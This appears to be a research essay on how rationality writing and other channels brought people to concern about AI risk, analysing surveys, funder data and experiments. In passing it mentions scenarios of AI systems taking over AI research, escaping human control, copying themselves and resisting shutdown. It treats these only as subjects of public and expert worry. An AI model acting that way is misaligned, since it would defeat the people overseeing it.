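| 2022 | 186 | 30.1 | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 558 | 30.5 | 28.5% | 15.6% |

The number of people taking the census is a poor measure of the community's size. Responses rose from 166 in 2009 to 1,090 in 2011, peaked at 3,083 in 2016, then dropped to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. A community doesn't shrink by nine-tenths in a year, so most of the 2017 fall must come from how widely the organisers advertised the census. In 2023 the organiser had it posted in different places on different days to see which brought in more people, and the total tripled. Even in years with many responses, the census missed many members. In 2012 some people whose lives revolved around the community had never heard of the census, because they went to meetups or used a chat channel and rarely looked at the site.

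Alexander's blog now has a much larger active audience than these counts suggest. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents, more than ten times as many as the forum's 2023 census. Two volunteer surveys aren't strictly comparable, but differences in advertising alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Age is more informative than the totals. If the same people had stayed and nobody had joined, the average age would have risen by about eleven years between 2012 and 2023, but it rose by less than three. So young people were still joining as older members left. In 2023, 47 respondents were under 20, or 8.5% of those who gave an age. The community still got somewhat older, with the share of people in their twenties falling from about 60% in 2011 to 43% in 2023.

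Rationality writing was also still the main way new readers came to LessWrong, at a time when LessWrong had become a minor way into effective altruism. Among the roughly 300 people in the 2023 census who had joined within the previous five years, 21.5% came through HPMOR, the novel Yudkowsky had finished in 2015, and 18.5% through Alexander's blog. Only 6.6% came from an effective altruism site.

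The forum's content has changed. One person who took the 2012 census described the site as "Social skills philosophy and AI theorists on the same site, not noticing each other." In 2023 the census organiser asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years. The 452 people who replied gave an average answer of 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. Respondents often named the AI content as the best thing about the site, but others named it as the worst, and some wanted a button to hide it.

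The rise in members who work in AI fits this change. The census counted 39 among nearly 1,200 respondents in 2012, and 82 among fewer than half as many in 2023. Part of the increase must come from the growth of the AI industry, and the census did not record whether these members worked on safety. Fewer people may be taking this route into EA, but those who reach the forum probably hear about AI risk sooner. A newcomer who arrives from HPMOR today will probably come across the argument within days, whereas in 2012 she might have read about cognitive biases for months first.

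### LessWrong and the public on the risk from AI

In 2012 most LessWrong users did not regard AI as the greatest danger. In that year's census, 13.5% of respondents (160 people) chose "unfriendly AI" as the disaster most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, behind an engineered pandemic (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). Nuclear war was only five votes behind AI. Although 56% of respondents had read all of HPMOR published by then, and a quarter had read nearly all of the Sequences, regular readers hadn't simply adopted Yudkowsky's ranking of dangers. But 13.5% is a low estimate of concern about AI risk on the forum, because someone could rank pandemics first and still think AI was dangerous enough to need work now.

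The general public has since come close to that figure. A Rethink Priorities report on public views of risk cites earlier polls by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks. The polls let people answer in their own words, and about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. This was a harder test than the 2012 census, which gave people a list that included AI. Rethink Priorities had found open questions too expensive for its larger polls, but thought them useful enough to put one to about 1,500 British adults in the summer of 2024.

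Seven per cent of American adults would be about 18 million people. The forum's largest census reached 3,083 people and Alexander's latest survey reached 5,975. Even if the true readership is a hundred times larger, it could account for only a small part of the 18 million, so most people who think of AI when asked about such dangers must have got the idea somewhere else. Mentioning AI to a pollster also shows much less commitment than being concerned about AI risk, and less still than changing one's work.

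### Channels that do not need the Sequences

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have been able to hear about the dangers of AI from ordinary news without visiting a specialist forum. News coverage reaches far more people than an essay on bias, but before the AI boom it brought very few into EA. In 2019 Rethink Priorities listed Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that covers EA's subjects, as a separate survey option for how people had heard of EA, and fewer than 1% of respondents chose it. In 2024, of the 65 people who said an article had introduced them to EA, three named articles about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX or its founder, the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, and three named a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill.

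Podcasts did better, at least for a time. They introduced 15.2% of the respondents who became involved in EA in 2020, nearly as many as 80,000 Hours. Most of these came from one programme, Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. In reply to a reader, Sleegers and Moss added that of 145 respondents who had first heard of EA through Harris, 79 were now highly engaged and 66 less so. So an interview with a popular host can produce committed members as well as casual ones. However, these 145 were interested enough in EA to fill in a survey about it, and they were a tiny part of Harris's audience. Podcasts also introduced a smaller share of the people who joined after 2022, so the effect of a few popular episodes may not last.

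80,000 Hours has grown more steadily. It was the first contact for 9% of people who entered EA in 2016, 25% of those who entered in 2018, and still about a quarter of the newest entrants in the 2024 survey. Many of them found the website by searching for something like "ethical careers" rather than for EA. In 2025 the organisation shifted its focus to helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and it also makes videos on the subject. A student looking for a worthwhile career may now read about AI risk on her first visit, whereas a few years earlier she might have read about malaria nets.

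That could introduce more people to the subject without persuading more of them. Moss reported that around 60% of those who put the long-term future first had previously prioritized another cause. One reader of the 2024 results worried that someone who would once have joined because of malaria nets and slowly come to accept the case about AI might now leave the site immediately.

Online courses take more effort than watching a video or reading a news story. An organiser of Estonia's national EA group estimated that more than 80% of its members had found EA or become involved through the group's courses. This is only one person's estimate, and the courses teach EA in general, but it suggests why a small course can matter more to a group than a large audience. People who came through courses are hard to identify in the surveys, because someone who takes a group's course after seeing it on Facebook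 could reasonably name the group, the course or Facebook as their source.

### New channels, some of the same authors

Two of the best-known works on AI risk from 2025 came from writers who had made their names in the rationality community. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others. It is an online scenario that describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research and then escape human control. Neither work requires readers to study cognitive biases first. Yudkowsky began teaching rationality in the 2000s after years of little progress with his own cause, AI risk. By 2025 he was arguing for that cause directly to a public that already used AI.

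Both works came out after the 2024 EA Survey, so its results can't show how many people they brought in. Sales and page views wouldn't show this either, because they count people who may have heard the argument, whether or not it persuaded them. Some of the book's buyers will have been longtime LessWrong readers who bought it out of loyalty.

The older channels also overlapped with the community. In 2019, a few people who said GiveWell or 80,000 Hours introduced them to EA added that LessWrong or a blog had led them to those organisations. More broadly, of the 1,196 respondents who described their first contact with EA in a 2024 survey, 55% were introduced through something that members of the movement had made or organised, including groups, advertisements, books and websites. News reports about ChatGPT are more independent, since the product would have made headlines even if LessWrong had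 never existed, but journalists who cover the danger often interview people from the community.

A reader whom Yudkowsky's book convinced in 2025 therefore became concerned through the community's most influential writer, but not through his rationality writing. A survey asking which author had most influenced her career would record the same answer, Yudkowsky, for her as for someone who had read all 333 essays.

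## Do these surveys show that the writing caused the concern?

The surveys don't show this on their own. The funder surveys record what people believe shaped their careers. Showing that the writing caused the concern requires estimating its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the person had never read the essays. A researcher who credits Yudkowsky might otherwise have heard the same argument on a podcast a year later, in which case his essays mainly made the concern start earlier. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows readers of the Sequences or HPMOR alongside similar people who read neither. There are controlled studies of a workshop and a conference, but both are small and neither is about reading.

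### How the 2020 survey scored an influence

Rose and Zabel's questionnaire produced four scores. Two come from open questions that respondents answered before they saw any list. These scores measure how often people put something among the four most important factors in their lives, and how many people mentioned it at all. The other two come from a list of 34 influences, which respondents rated one by one and then narrowed down to the three that had helped them most.

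The ratings need some arithmetic. As Open Philanthropy explains, "slightly helped" earned an influence 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the three degrees of hindrance cost it the same amounts. Respondents could use each of the two strongest answers at most three times. They could also tick several answers for one influence, and Rose then took the average. Here are the ratings of Ana, an invented respondent:

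| Influence | Her answer | Points | Points × her weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's writing | Helped a lot | 10 | 200 |
| EA groups | Helped | 3 | 60 |
| 80,000 Hours | Slightly helped | 1 | 20 |
| LessWrong | Slightly hindered, and helped | (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 | 20 |
| CFAR | Hindered | −3 | −60 |
| Total | | 12 | 240 |

Ana's weight is a guess at how much good her career will do for the long-term future. A respondent with a weight of 40 would count twice as much as Ana. Open Philanthropy had one adviser give a weight to each of the 217 people, many of whom that adviser didn't know. Other advisers then changed the weights they disagreed with. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger.

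The weights can change the ranking. Ben, another invented respondent, has a weight of 100. He reports that his EA group helped him (3 points) and that Yudkowsky's writing slightly helped (1 point). If Ana and Ben count equally, Yudkowsky beats the groups by 11 points to 6. With the weights, the groups beat Yudkowsky by 360 to 300. In the real survey, OpenAI did much better on the weighted scores because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

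Rose prefers the weighted scores but acknowledges that they are rough. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, and he would give some individuals quite different numbers if he did it again. The main results hardly changed when he dropped roughly the lowest-weighted 30%. This gives some reassurance about the people the advisers knew least, but it doesn't test the few very large weights, which matter most.

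Ana's answers to the other questions would give Yudkowsky very different amounts of credit. He has 10 of her 12 net points. If she names him among the three most helpful items on the list, he gets a third of her votes. Suppose her four top factors are her partner, an internship, her university group and "reading LessWrong and the Sequences". Rose sometimes split such an answer between two items, which would give Yudkowsky's writing half a listing out of four, or 12.5%.

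### Different questions, different rankings

The survey's actual rankings also depended on whether respondents were given a list. Local and student EA groups came first or tied for first without a list, but fourth or seventh with one. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th without a list to first or second with one. Rose suggests more or less ignoring Open Philanthropy's result. It ran the survey and could see who gave each answer, and some respondents may have been thanking it for projects it had funded.

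He then checked 50 respondents in detail. Anyone who lists LessWrong among the most important things in her life should also rank it above any of the 34 influences that she left off her list of top factors. But about 20% of the 50 named one organisation, text or meeting place as a top factor, then preferred a different one when they chose from the list. Rose attributes this to respondents being "humans filling out very long web forms".

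He is more suspicious of the answers people gave when shown the list, because someone asked whether an organisation helped her may instead say whether she likes it. But a list can remind people of something important they had forgotten. He recommends weighting all four scores about equally and being somewhat distrustful of the results in general.

Yudkowsky's writing did well on most of the four scores, but all four rely on the same people's explanations of their own lives. If those people share a mistaken idea of what changed them, all four scores will reflect that mistake.

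Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the survey results as mainly data about success stories, so they leave out anyone the writing put off altogether. Suppose the essays win over 30 people but put off 50 others who would otherwise have joined through a university group. The field would be 20 people smaller because of the essays, but a survey of its members would include the 30 who credit the essays and none of the 50 who stayed away. Nothing suggests that the essays have had a net negative effect, but these surveys could not detect one.

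### Eleven per cent of workers is not eleven per cent of readers

In the 2023 funder survey, 11% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among their top four influences. The respondents were already in the field and were looking back on what they had read, so this figure doesn't measure how persuasive the writing is. Measuring that would require following readers to see what they did afterward.

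Some round, entirely invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Say that 1,000 people work on AI risk and 110 of them, or 11%, name a certain author. How many of his readers end up in the field depends on how many readers he has:

| Readers | Readers for each worker who names him | Readers for each extra worker, if half would have entered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 90 | about 180 |
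| 100,000 | about 900 | about 1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | about 9,000 | about 18,000 |

The 11% is the same in every row. Someone deciding whether to print the book and give it away needs the last column, but the survey doesn't include the number of readers or the share who would have entered anyway. If 90% of the 110 would have entered without him, the author added 11 people, and if none would have, he added all 110. The last column would also only describe people who found the author themselves, and a student given a free copy she didn't ask for is probably less likely to finish it.

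He may also have influenced more than 110 of the workers. Perhaps 300 of the 1,000 read him, and some of the other 190 readers changed their minds because of his writing but named a mentor and a first job instead.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* concludes from the funder's surveys, together with anecdotes, that "intentional efforts make a big difference to individual career trajectories". This is plausible as a general claim, since 60% of respondents name something the funder supports and it would be strange if none of it had made any difference. Estimating how much difference it made depends on whether people can judge what they would have done otherwise. In 2020 Rose and Zabel told respondents not to worry about this while brainstorming, and asked about it later. None of the four scores subtracts anything for what respondents would have done otherwise.

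### People who were already on their way

Selection, the tendency of people already inclined to a view to seek out writing and groups that support it, can make the writing look influential when it has had no effect. In a hypothetical case with the same 1,000 workers, the author has 100,000 readers, and 2 million people could in principle enter the field. Of those 2 million, 100,000 have been fascinated by future technology since childhood. One in a hundred of these enthusiasts ends up working on AI risk, whether or not they read the author, and nobody else does. The author's readers include 30,000 enthusiasts, so 300 readers enter the field. The other 700 workers come from the 1.9 million people who never read him. Readers are then about eight times as likely as non-readers to work on AI risk, even though the writing has had no effect. The 110 workers who name him could still be sincere.

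The truth is unlikely to be that extreme, but some of it must be selection, since many of LessWrong's first users came from futurist mailing lists. The 2020 survey asked people to compare themselves with others of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. This does not rule out selection, because the instructions did not require those peers to be as altruistic as the respondent. A person who was already more altruistic than her classmates would probably have had a different career from theirs even without reading any essays.

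Researchers in other fields have measured how badly selection can mislead. Azzam, Bates and Fairris (2022) studied a "learning community" meant to stop first-year students at an American public university from dropping out. Its effect looked large and positive when they used the usual statistical methods for non-random data, but they found no discernible effect when they randomly assigned places among students who had agreed to this. The contrast does not prove that the whole apparent benefit was selection, because the students who agreed to the experiment may have differed from those who joined in the ordinary way, a possibility the researchers also explored.

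AI safety programmes face the same difficulty. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) notes that 30% of alumni of the MATS research fellowship reported that they would have taken part for no pay. People that keen would often have found another way into the field. Reading is likely to be at least as selective as a fellowship, because readers select themselves and few people finish 600,000 words on reasoning unless they were already receptive.

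### Hindsight

Respondents to the 2020 survey may also have misremembered their younger selves as more receptive to these ideas than they were, and Open Philanthropy added that some might want to present themselves as "ideal EAs" who had always been sympathetic. Either would make the writing look less influential than it was, because people who say they always cared about the future won't credit a book for making them care.

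Respondents can also overstate the writing's influence. Someone in a community that admires the Sequences can easily credit them with changing her life. Rose mentions, without endorsing, the view that people overrate how much particular events affected them, especially when the effect isn't obvious. His example is the claim that a literature class made someone more empathetic. The claim that a blog made someone more rational seems similar.

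Asking directly about the counterfactual helps only a little. In case studies of former workshop participants who had gone on to work on existential risk, CFAR (2017) compared their actual paths with "guesses" at what would have happened if they had never become involved. In its impact report, CFAR called this one of several tricky questions, along with how large the effect on the world was and which part of a person's involvement had mattered. The participants knew their own lives better than any outsider, but they could not observe what would have happened without their involvement.

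### Shared credit

Most people in the field had several influences, and the surveys have no good way to divide the credit. Suppose Ana would have stayed a payments programmer if she had missed either the essays or her university group. The counterfactual effect of each is then one whole career, so adding the two effects counts her career twice.

Now suppose either would have been enough. Without the essays, the group would still have brought her in, so the counterfactual effect of the essays is zero, and by the same reasoning so is the group's. Yet she would not have entered the field without at least one of them. Rose's practice of splitting an answer in half would give each 0.5 in both cases. That keeps the totals sensible, but a funder could not learn from the scores what would happen if one of the two disappeared.

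The second situation has probably become more common as the argument about AI has spread beyond LessWrong. The same essay could therefore have made a large difference to whether a reader in 2008 became concerned, but almost no difference for an equally enthusiastic reader today.

The surveys also miss some indirect influence. If the organiser of a university group became worried about AI through the Sequences and then persuaded ten members, those members will name the group, and the surveys will understate the importance of the writing.

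### Would someone else have done the job?

Thomas-Walters argues that placing someone in a job adds to the field only if that person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. In the invented example, 55 of the 110 workers who name the author would not have entered the field without him. If 30 of those 55 hold jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have taken, he has added 25 workers, less than a quarter of the 110.

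The right size of this deduction depends on which people the field is short of. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 and thinks the scarce people are senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. On that view, another junior researcher mostly takes a post that someone else would have filled. A person who starts a new organisation displaces nobody and creates posts for others. Hardly anyone has collected evidence on this, because it means asking employers who else they could have hired.

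Replaceability applies to jobs but not to beliefs, because if an essay convinces one more voter or civil servant that AI is dangerous, no one else has to become less worried.

Counting only the people who would never otherwise have joined the field can understate an author's effect, because it leaves out those who would have joined later without him. One person quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected to have ended up in AI governance regardless, but thought that a grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner. If the author in the example brought the other 55 workers into the field two years early, he added 110 years of work, which matters a good deal to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon.

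### Studies that could find a cause

The clearest test would be a lottery. A researcher could find 2,000 students who want a free copy of HPMOR, send it to a randomly chosen half, and ask all of them about AI two years later. Because the choice was random, the two halves should start out alike in enthusiasm, intelligence and everything else. If 15% of the students who were sent the book and 10% of the others were then concerned about AI risk, sending the book would have raised the share by 5 percentage points.

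Some students given the book won't open it, and some of the others will read it free online. If 60% of the first half and 20% of the second read the story, the offer changed whether 40% of the students read it. Dividing 5 by 40 gives a rise in concern of 12.5 percentage points among those who read it because of the offer, provided that the offer affected their concern only by getting them to read the story.

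Belief is much easier to study this way than careers. By the usual statistical conventions, a study needs about 700 students in each half to detect a rise in concern from 10% to 15%. To detect a doubling in the chance of entering the field, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it needs more than 23,000 in each half. Finding no effect on careers in a trial of a few hundred people would therefore be very weak evidence that the book has none.

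CFAR ran a tiny lottery in 2012, randomly admitting 15 applicants to its early workshops and keeping 17 as controls. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports that the trial found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve their problems, but warns that a small sample with many outcomes tends to produce false positives. None of these results concerned AI. Larger lotteries can find lasting effects from short programmes. When researchers randomly offered high-school students places in summer science programmes at an elite technical institution, those with offers were more likely to graduate from elite colleges.

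CFAR gave up randomising for its next study because it would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Instead, Keys surveyed participants before a workshop and about a year after it, and 135 of the 196 who answered the first survey answered the second. They reported being happier, more conscientious and more motivated at work, but not earning more. Keys did not measure concern about AI. Without a control group, the reported gains could have come from participants maturing, or recovering from a bad period that had led them to sign up. Keys found that people who answered after a longer gap had not improved more, which counts against steady maturing. He had weaker evidence about recovery, which came from asking his colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or low point. Five replied, and they leaned very slightly towards high.

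A before-and-after survey is more convincing with a comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) ran such a survey around EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference that they helped to organise. They surveyed attendees shortly before the event and six months later, and asked the same questions of people in the movement who had not attended. One question asked how much priority effective altruism should give to AI risk, on a scale from 0 to 4. They found no significant difference between the two groups' changes on AI risk or any other measure except donations, and they attributed that difference to the timing of people's annual gifts. For most measures, they could rule out effects larger than about 20%.

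Attendees usually report that these conferences affect them a great deal, so this result is a useful warning about self-reports, but it is weak evidence that the conferences have little effect. The sample had only 78 people, and the attendees among them were about 15% of those at the conference. If one in ten attendees changed career because of the conference, the study would have included only a handful of them. Most respondents were already involved in effective altruism and had presumably heard the case for concern about AI, so few were left to persuade. And because the analysis compared averages, people who became more worried about AI could have cancelled out others who became less worried.

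Thomas-Walters recommends a cheaper method for programmes that turn applicants away. Selectors score the applications and admit everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly the same, so if those admitted are far more likely to be working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Selectors don't predict applicants' success accurately enough to undermine this comparison. In one exercise she cites, a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior researchers, and one of the two who turned out strongest had at first seemed below average.

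Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety programmes and found that none had published a comparison of this kind or one with any other control group. Several take only 12 to 30 people at a time, so they would have to pool their data. A commenter who works on one such programme objected that he runs it mainly for the best three participants in each group, and a comparison at the cut-off would never include them. Another commenter asked about programmes that owe most of their impact to a few people. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to those near the cut-off. The method could work for rationality workshops and summer camps, because they have applicants, but not for a blog that anyone can read.

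For books, translation offers a substitute. If a novel comes out in Polish several years before Turkish, a researcher could check whether interest in AI risk rises more among Polish speakers than Turkish speakers during those years. News about AI that reaches both groups equally wouldn't affect the comparison. But volunteers translate a book where it already has fans, so interest may have been growing there anyway. Nobody seems to have tried this with HPMOR or the Sequences.

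A survey of new readers would be even easier. LessWrong's census covers people who have already joined, often years after their first visit, when many no longer remember what they used to think. If the site asked people how worried they were about AI on the day they registered, and again a year later, it would have a record of their earlier views that didn't depend on memory. That would show how many were already worried when they joined, though not what would have happened to the same people without the site.

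## How could reading about biased thinking lead someone to worry about AI?

Lessons about biased thinking can weaken common reasons for ignoring the argument that AI is dangerous, such as that it sounds like science fiction or that nobody can be certain of it, but they don't contain the argument itself. A reader who has learned to distrust those reactions may consider the argument more fairly. This is a plausible route from the essays to concern about AI risk, but experiments so far give it little support. Forecasters who already knew these lessons well hardly changed their minds after weeks of argument about AI.

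Yudkowsky gave the fullest statement of the idea in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He reviewed psychologists' experiments on errors of judgement and asked how those errors would affect thinking about human extinction. He made his case about AI risk in a separate chapter for the same book. When he shared drafts of both chapters in *Two draft papers* (2006), he advised readers to start with the one on biases.

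### A sceptic reads about bias

Maya, a hypothetical reader, is an accountant who wants to make better decisions at work. She thinks of dangerous AI as something from films and puts the chance that it will kill everyone this century at zero.

Maya starts with scope neglect, the tendency to feel the same about very different numbers of victims. Yudkowsky's example is an experiment that asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to picture one exhausted bird and decide how much to pay based on that image. Yudkowsky argues that people respond to human deaths in a similar way, because "the brain cannot multiply by six billion". Maya accepts that losing all 8 billion people would be 40 million times as bad as an air crash that kills 200.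 But she still thinks the chance of it happening is zero, so she isn't worried.

Next she reads about dismissing claims because they sound absurd. A claim often sounds absurd because nothing like it has happened to the listener. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible, and nobody remembers an extinction. Experts make the same mistake. When Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make weapons, the physicist Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" Maya realises that she got her zero from the resemblance to a film, which is no evidence either way. She tries to estimate the chance in parts instead:

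- a 50% chance that machines far more capable than people arrive this century
- a 10% chance that such machines have badly wrong goals
- a 20% chance that people then fail to correct or stop them

Multiplied together, these give 1%.

After reading the essays on motivated reasoning, Maya looks at that last number again. People ask whether the evidence forces them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but for one they like, Yudkowsky writes, they ask only "if the evidence allows one to accept the conclusion". Maya had liked the thought that somebody would simply switch the machine off, and had never checked it. She raises her 20% to 40%, which brings the total to 2%.

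She still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. But the essays also teach her to act on probabilities rather than wait for certainty. Yudkowsky describes an investment with a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It "looks like a steady winner", but on average it loses $10.20 each time. By the same arithmetic, a 2% chance of losing 8 billion people is as bad as the certain loss of 160 million.

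Maya is now worried about AI risk, but she assumes that specialists are dealing with it. The last bias Yudkowsky discusses is bystander apathy. In one experiment, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming under the door, but only 10% did when two other people, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why nobody is acting on a threat to humanity are taking their cue from others in the same way. He turned this point into a demand in HPMOR, where Harry tells Hermione that "heroic responsibility" means "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". By this standard, someone who tells a teacher about a problem is still responsible for it.

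So Maya works out what she could do herself. If 10,000 people could together cut the risk from 2% to 1.9%, they would save 8 million lives on average, or 800 per person. If she instead gave $6,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, she would save 48 lives. She starts looking for a job in AI safety.

The lessons gave Maya a reason to replace zero with a real estimate, but none of the numbers in it. If those 10,000 people together could reduce the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each would save 8 lives, and the charity would save six times as many. She needs to know about AI to choose between the two figures.

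Yudkowsky describes his own change of mind in a similar way. People who feel good about a technology tend to judge its benefits high and its risks low, even when the two are unrelated. By his account, this bias explains why AI once gave him "not the least anxiety", when he expected larger benefits from it than from any other technology. He says he changed his mind by working through the problems in detail. His opinion of the benefits stayed much the same, but AI became one of the technologies that worried him most.

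### The same lessons can support doubt

The same essays can also make a reader more sceptical about AI risk. One covers the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story is more likely than a less detailed version of it. In the classic experiment, 89% of students thought a woman described as politically active was more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than to be a bank teller. Each detail also lowers the probability of a story in which an AI improves itself, hides its aims and seizes a laboratory. If seven things must all happen and each is 90% likely, the chance of all seven is 48%.

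Yudkowsky uses the same research to support concern. If any one of seven independent events would be enough to cause a disaster and each is 10% likely, the chance of at least one happening is 52%, and people tend to underestimate such chances. He argues that extinction fits this pattern because it could happen in many ways. Both calculations are correct. The disagreement is over whether an AI catastrophe requires everything to go wrong or only one thing, and knowing about the fallacy doesn't settle that.

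Base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before, are just as flexible, because they depend on what counts as similar. One possible comparison is with the many past predictions that the world would end, which were wrong. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while people concerned about AI started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group could say it was following the advice to start from experience.

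Another reason for doubt is that arguments about extinction can multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* argues that the way people write numbers distorts these calculations. People write the stakes as powers of ten, which are easy to make vastly larger, but they write probabilities as percentages. A very small percentage needs a long row of zeros, so people stop too early and settle on a probability that is too high. According to the post, there is a good case that AI safety work has less than a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of being effective. At those odds, even work that could save a trillion trillion lives would have almost no expected value.

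Research on overconfidence gives a good reply. In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. Nobody has nearly enough evidence about a new field of research to justify odds of 10<sup>50</sup> to one. Maya's 2% is also far from tiny. However, her own share of the reduction is only one in 10 million, and a cautious person might reasonably distrust a career plan that depends on such a small number.

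Overconfidence also affects people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, he considered this "complete gibberish". He also warns that learning about biases can make people worse at changing their minds. In one study of political arguments, the best-informed students were the most prone to bias, because they had more ways to attack evidence they disliked. A reader who uses the essays to attack evidence she dislikes will mostly get better at defending the opinion she started with.

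### Does learning about biases make people less biased?

For reading about biased thinking to change how people think about AI, they must remember the lessons and apply them to a subject the lessons didn't cover. Some of the experiments described in Yudkowsky's own chapter are discouraging. In one, researchers asked people whether a city had been negligent in not guarding a drawbridge against floods. Among people who didn't know what had happened next, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those told a flood had occurred, 57% called the city negligent. The researchers warned a third group about this hindsight bias, and 56% still called the city negligent.

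Training with practice does better. In another experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside the range 34% of the time before training and 19% of the time afterwards. If their confidence had been accurate, it would have fallen outside only 2% of the time.

Later research is more encouraging. The psychologist Carey Morewedge and his colleagues reported in 2015 that a single training video or computer game reduced several biases, and that much of the improvement lasted at least two months. In a later experiment, graduate students who had played one of the games did better on a business case that they didn't know was a test, so the training can carry over to a new problem. But the games gave players practice and personal feedback, which an essay can't provide, though a devoted reader of the Sequences spends far longer on the subject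 than anyone spent on these games.

### Arguing with forecasters

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, already think in probabilities, look for base rates and watch for their own biases. If those habits alone made the case for worrying about AI convincing, superforecasters should be among the easiest people to convince.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, because they were unlikely to be embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast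 about the distant future. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how worried other people would be.

In a follow-up in the spring of 2023, Rosenberg and his team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the experts. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. These are the median answers:

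| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both expected very powerful AI this century, and much of their disagreement was about what would happen after that, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments but would change their minds if they saw AI do something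 dangerous, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

The drop in the concerned group's median does not necessarily mean that the sceptics persuaded them either. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4's release. AI has also improved so much since 2023 that the same 22 people might now answer quite differently.

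Some of the sceptics clearly accepted the lesson that small probabilities can be worth acting on. One said that a 1% risk was a high risk, and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. So a person can learn to take small probabilities seriously and still think the risk from AI is very small. Because the researchers chose people who strongly disagreed, the study can't show how an undecided reader would react. But it is good evidence that careful thinking about probability does not by itself lead to concern about AI.

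### Trying the arguments on everyone else

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested short readings on AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Each received one of four passages at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

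A bigger test with the general public had a similar result. In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 American adults in October 2025 about 16 possible problems with AI. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and half also saw a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence included the argument about machines resisting shutdown. Overall, the longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, again too little to distinguish from no effect. Many participants were already worried about AI, though superintelligence ranked only 13th among the 16 problems.

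A live event changed more people's views. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience before and after Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

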